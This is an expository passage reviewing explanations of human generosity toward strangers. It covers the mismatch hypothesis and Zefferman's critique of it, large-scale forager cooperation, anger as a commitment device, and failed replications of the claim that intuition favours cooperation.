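Delton and colleagues simulated 500 agents over 10,000 generations to see whether selection would favour this kind of generosity. Each pair played either a single prisoner's dilemma or a repeated one, and each agent received an unreliable clue about which it was. Agents combined the clue with the true frequency of each kind of game to form the most accurate belief possible. The trait that evolved was an agent's chance of cooperating when it believed the game was one-shot, and this chance started near zero.

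With the payoffs above, when half of all games were one-shot and clues were of medium quality, an agent that believed a game was one-shot had a 16% chance of being wrong. Such agents evolved to cooperate 96% of the time when repeated games averaged ten rounds, and 87% of the time when they averaged five. Better clues cut the chance of being wrong to 7%, and agents then cooperated 47% of the time in the ten-round version. The drop makes sense because 7% is only just above 1 in 18, so selection for cooperating was probably weak.

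In another set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to conclude that a game was one-shot could evolve. They evolved to need so much evidence that they cooperated in about 60% of one-shot games and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

Players in real experiments usually say they believe the game is one-shot. If Delton and colleagues are right, this is not evidence against the mismatch hypothesis, because their agents cooperate even when they believe this. They add that what people say may differ from what guides their choices. Verbal promises of anonymity often fail to make players more selfish, while a procedure that visibly guarantees anonymity does reduce giving. They also cite an experiment in which stylised eyes made people more generous, but Raihani and Bshary list failed attempts to replicate that result. This makes the hypothesis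 hard to test, because a player who knowingly gives to a stranger could be following either an instinct or an internalised norm.

### Partners who forgive a bad start

In the model, cooperating gains as much as 17 units only because a player who defects at first must keep defecting. McNally and Tanner pointed out in a letter that real people can defect at first and start cooperating if the relationship turns out to last. The table gives a player's earnings over the same ten rounds against two kinds of partner. Tit for two tats is more patient than tit for tat because it defects only after its partner defects twice in a row.

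| Partner's strategy | Player always cooperates | Player always defects | Player defects once, then cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 20 | 3 | 18 |
| Tit for two tats | 20 | 6 | 21 |

If the game repeats, opening with cooperation against tit for tat earns only 2 units more than holding back, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of repetition is above 1 in 3. Against the more patient partner, opening with cooperation earns 1 unit less than holding back, even if the two are certain to meet again.

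Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, concede that hesitant strategies would weaken selection for generosity but argue that selection would still favor it. They also argue that a hesitant strategy could not represent real people, who are generous from the first move. That is a poor reason for leaving hesitant strategies out of the model, since the model is supposed to explain why people don't hesitate.

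Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, re-ran the model with other strategies. The original strategies produced similar levels of generosity, but generosity fell when defectors could repent after the first round. He then made the repentant agents stop cooperating with anyone who later defected, and started 5% of the population on tit for two tats. One-shot cooperation almost disappeared, and agents defected in the first round even when they had strong evidence that they would meet their partner again.

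Zefferman also analysed the case where agents get no clue at all, which should favour generosity most. With the original strategies, one-shot cooperation was stable in about 85% of the combinations of payoffs and game lengths. It was stable in 64% with simple repentance and in none with the last mixture.

He explains these results with the folk theorem of game theory. When players are likely enough to meet again, almost any pattern of behaviour can be an equilibrium, as long as players withhold cooperation from anyone who departs from it. A long history of repeated dealings therefore doesn't predict generosity. Groups with different histories would settle on different rules, and a child born into any of them would do best to learn the local rules. Zefferman calls the capacity to learn them "norm psychology".

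Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication*, reply that their model predicts everything Zefferman found. If defecting first is the best move in a relationship that is certain to last, an agent loses nothing by mistaking that relationship for a single meeting. They had assumed that people evolved to reciprocate, and asked what is added by uncertainty over whether a meeting will be repeated. They note that leading defenders of cultural explanations also assume reciprocity.

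Zefferman's result refutes less than his title suggests. If people already open lasting relationships generously, uncertainty does extend that generosity to brief ones. But he shows that repeated dealings alone need not make people open generously. Raihani and Bshary suggest a useful experiment, testing whether people forgive a partner who defects at first and then cooperates.

The two views can also be combined. If everyone in a group expects generosity at a first meeting, a member who holds back may lose a long partnership, so it makes sense to follow the norm even when a second meeting is unlikely. In a group where people hold back first and warm up later, the same reasoning leads to little generosity. Zefferman describes conditions in which isolated groups are equally likely to settle on either norm. Since the generous groups would earn more, competition between groups could spread their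 norm. On this account, people evolved a general caution about losing partners and learn how their group expects them to treat a stranger.

André (2023), in *Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem*, argues that the existence of many equilibria does not make cultural group selection necessary, because many of them are arbitrary. For example, cooperating only on odd-numbered days benefits an individual if everyone else does it, but nobody gains by being the first to tell odd days from even ones, so a series of small, useful mutations would never produce the ability. This is a good argument about genes, but it does less to defend the 2011 model, because holding back at first is not arbitrary in the same way. Against a patient partner, holding back at first earns 21 units, more than always cooperating or always defecting. The argument is also weaker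 for culture, since people can agree to cooperate on odd-numbered days.

### Small bands and large hunts

An instinct that all humans share does not by itself explain why societies differ. Defenders of the mismatch hypothesis could add that the instinct responds to local experience, making people warier where strangers seldom return. But if generosity came from mistaking strangers for long-term companions, the mistake should be most common where almost everyone a person meets is a long-term companion. Instead, people in market societies made higher offers than people who buy little of their food, and larger communities punished low offers more.

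The cultural account has a similar difficulty. Competition between groups favours generosity towards one's own group, but Raihani and Bshary ask why players would assume that an anonymous partner belongs to it. They also doubt that members of the same group would often be strangers with no prospect of meeting again.

In *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, Boyd and Richerson dispute the premise that ancestral cooperation usually took place in bands of 20 or 30, citing cases in which foragers cooperated in much larger numbers. In 1771 an explorer saw between 350 and 600 people hunting caribou together near the Coppermine River in northern Canada. About 8,500 years ago, hunters in what is now Colorado drove some 200 bison into a ravine, and archaeologists estimate from the amount of meat that 150 people took part. Every spring, the Yurok of northern California built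 a salmon weir across the Klamath River, with several hundred men cutting timber and about 70 putting it in place. William Buckley, a convict transported to Australia in 1803, escaped and lived with Aboriginal people for decades. He described an attack by 300 men.

Reciprocity does not easily explain cooperation on this scale. In a battle with 300 on each side, one man who hangs back hardly changes the result, and if his comrades responded by hanging back too, they would let down everyone else. Boyd and Richerson conclude that people evolved to cooperate in large groups, so large-scale cooperation today is not a mistake made by minds adapted to small bands.

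They admit that they looked for evidence where they expected to find it. Most of their cases also come from the last 12,000 years. Some are far older, such as a Neanderthal reindeer hunt in Germany about 54,000 years ago and bison kills in Spain about 400,000 years ago, but archaeologists have to infer the number of hunters at such sites from the bones and the landscape.

This evidence counts against the idea that large joint projects were new to humans when farming began. It matters less for Delton and colleagues' model, which concerns two people meeting for the first time. A seasonal hunt brought together people from several bands, and strangers who met there might well meet again the next year. Some of these projects also gave people a private reason to help. In the net hunts of the Congo Basin, for example, the owner of a net owns what it catches.

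Stone fish traps are another example. Until the wall is complete, fish escape at low tide, so an unfinished trap is worth much less than a finished one. Raihani and Bshary argue that many real joint projects have uneven returns like this, unlike the public goods game, where every dollar earns the same. In the extreme case, called the volunteer's dilemma, a single volunteer is enough. Suppose each of four people gains 10 units if somebody does a job that costs 2. If each of the others volunteers with probability p, nobody else does so with probability (1 − p)³, and volunteering is worthwhile when

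10 × (1 − p)³ > 2.

The two sides are equal when p is about 42%, so in equilibrium each person volunteers a little less than half the time. Someone used to such situations might well contribute some of the time, or give a moderate amount, in a laboratory game where giving never increases their own earnings.

Raihani and Bshary suggest other private benefits. A small favour can reveal whether a stranger is worth having as a partner, and traders who swap goods a little at a time lose only one instalment to a cheat. These benefits disappear in an anonymous one-shot game. Raihani and Bshary accept that helping there would not be adaptive on any of these accounts, so generosity in the laboratory would still be a misapplied habit.

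### Anger as a commitment

These explanations are about helping, and they do not easily explain why a responder in the ultimatum game gives up money to hurt the proposer. The economist Robert Frank, drawing on earlier work by Thomas Schelling, proposed in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as anger and guilt commit people to acts that would be foolish to choose at the time, and that people benefit from being known to have such commitments.

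In the ultimatum game, a proposer who knows that the responder will angrily refuse anything less than half does best by offering half. The responder therefore gains from this anger without having to refuse an offer.

Guilt can help both sides in a trust game. Suppose the sender has 3 euros and can keep them or send them to a trustee, who receives double and decides how much to return. If the sender knows the trustee is selfish, the sender keeps the 3 euros and the trustee gets nothing. If the sender knows the trustee would feel bad about returning less than 4, the sender hands over the money and ends with 4 euros, while the trustee ends with 2.

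This account needs neither repeated dealings nor competition between groups, and it explains spite as well as kindness. Its main weakness is that people can pretend they would refuse a low offer. Someone who pretends gets the same fair offers as someone who really would refuse, and can still accept a low one, so selection should favour pretending. Defenders of the account reply that people plainly do refuse low offers, so evolution must have found a way to make the commitment credible. But this assumes that refusals are commitments, which is what they need to show. Also, if proposers can choose whom to deal with, they will avoid people who refuse low offers.

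A shared capacity for anger also does not explain why Tsimane responders accepted every offer while the Hadza often refused low ones. Anger could explain this difference only if people learned from those around them which offers are insulting. A norm could then set the lowest acceptable offer, and anger could make people refuse anything below it.

### Rules of thumb from daily life

The social heuristics hypothesis lies between the instinct and norm explanations. According to this hypothesis, people learn to cooperate by default because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life, where they deal with one another repeatedly. They then cooperate in unfamiliar situations too, unless they stop to think. As in the mismatch hypothesis, people misapply a rule that serves them well elsewhere, but here they learn the rule within their own lifetime, so it can differ between places. The experiment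 in which students became more generous after about 50 rounds of profitable cooperation supports the social heuristics hypothesis.

If cooperation is the default, people should cooperate more when they decide intuitively than when they reflect. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* calls this prediction crucial to the hypothesis. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak tested it in an anonymous four-person public goods game by making some players decide quickly and others wait. Among players who kept to the time limits, the hurried ones gave 15.3 percentage points more.

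In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) combined 21 new runs of the experiment, with methods registered in advance. When they counted only players who kept to the time limits, as the original study had, hurried players gave 10.4 points more than those who waited. When they counted everyone, hurried players gave 0.4 points *less*, compared with 8.6 points more in the original data.

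The two counts differ because about 66% of the hurried players answered too late, while only 7.5% of those told to wait answered too early. Suppose hurrying has no effect, but naturally quick people give 60% of their money and slower people give 48%. Leaving out the slow two thirds of the hurried group raises its average to 60%, while the waiting group keeps nearly everyone and averages about 52%. An 8-point gap appears although the time limit changed nobody's decision. Bouwmeester and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with no causal effect of time pressure.

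Later experiments have not re-established the prediction. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018) used tests designed to avoid such problems and found support for the hypothesis. But the same researchers then worked with Simon Gächter on a larger study of 3,653 people, *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (Isler, Gächter and colleagues, 2021). They first gave hurried players a 10-second limit, which nearly 94% met, and it made no significant difference to contributions. When they cut the limit to 5 seconds, hurried players contributed slightly less on average, 6.2 tokens out of 10 compared with 6.5.

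That fall came entirely from a version of the game where the money starts in the common fund and players choose how much to take out. In the ordinary version, hurried and patient players gave the same amount. The only result supporting the hypothesis was that 0.8% of hurried players in the ordinary version gave nothing, compared with 4.8% of those who waited. Isler and colleagues conclude that intuition has small effects, and that most one-shot cooperation reflects a willingness to cooperate when others are expected to. That describes the motive well but does not explain how people acquired it.

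Players' misunderstanding of the payoffs also complicates these experiments. Only 44% of players in the ordinary version correctly identified the choice that would earn them the most, compared with 62% in the version where they took money out. A player who gives less after thinking for longer may have overcome a generous impulse, or may just have worked out the payoffs.

The results also depend on the details of the experiment. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found that time pressure increased cooperation when they described the game as a competition but not when they described it in the standard way. In Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, players under extreme time pressure tended to be selfish.

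The failed replication removes the best-known evidence that people's first impulse is to cooperate. People may still bring cooperative habits to the game, since a habit can survive a few seconds' thought. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* reports that players cooperated most at the start of each new pairing and then followed their partners' behaviour. Someone who expects decent treatment would behave this way whether the expectation came from childhood norms, profitable everyday dealings or genes.

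Researchers could separate some of these explanations by comparing people who grew up with the same norms but now differ in how often they deal with the same people, such as a village shopkeeper with regular customers and a taxi driver who rarely sees a passenger twice. If generosity is a rule of thumb from daily life, the shopkeeper should give more to an anonymous stranger than the driver does. If it comes mainly from childhood norms or from instinct, their jobs should make little difference.
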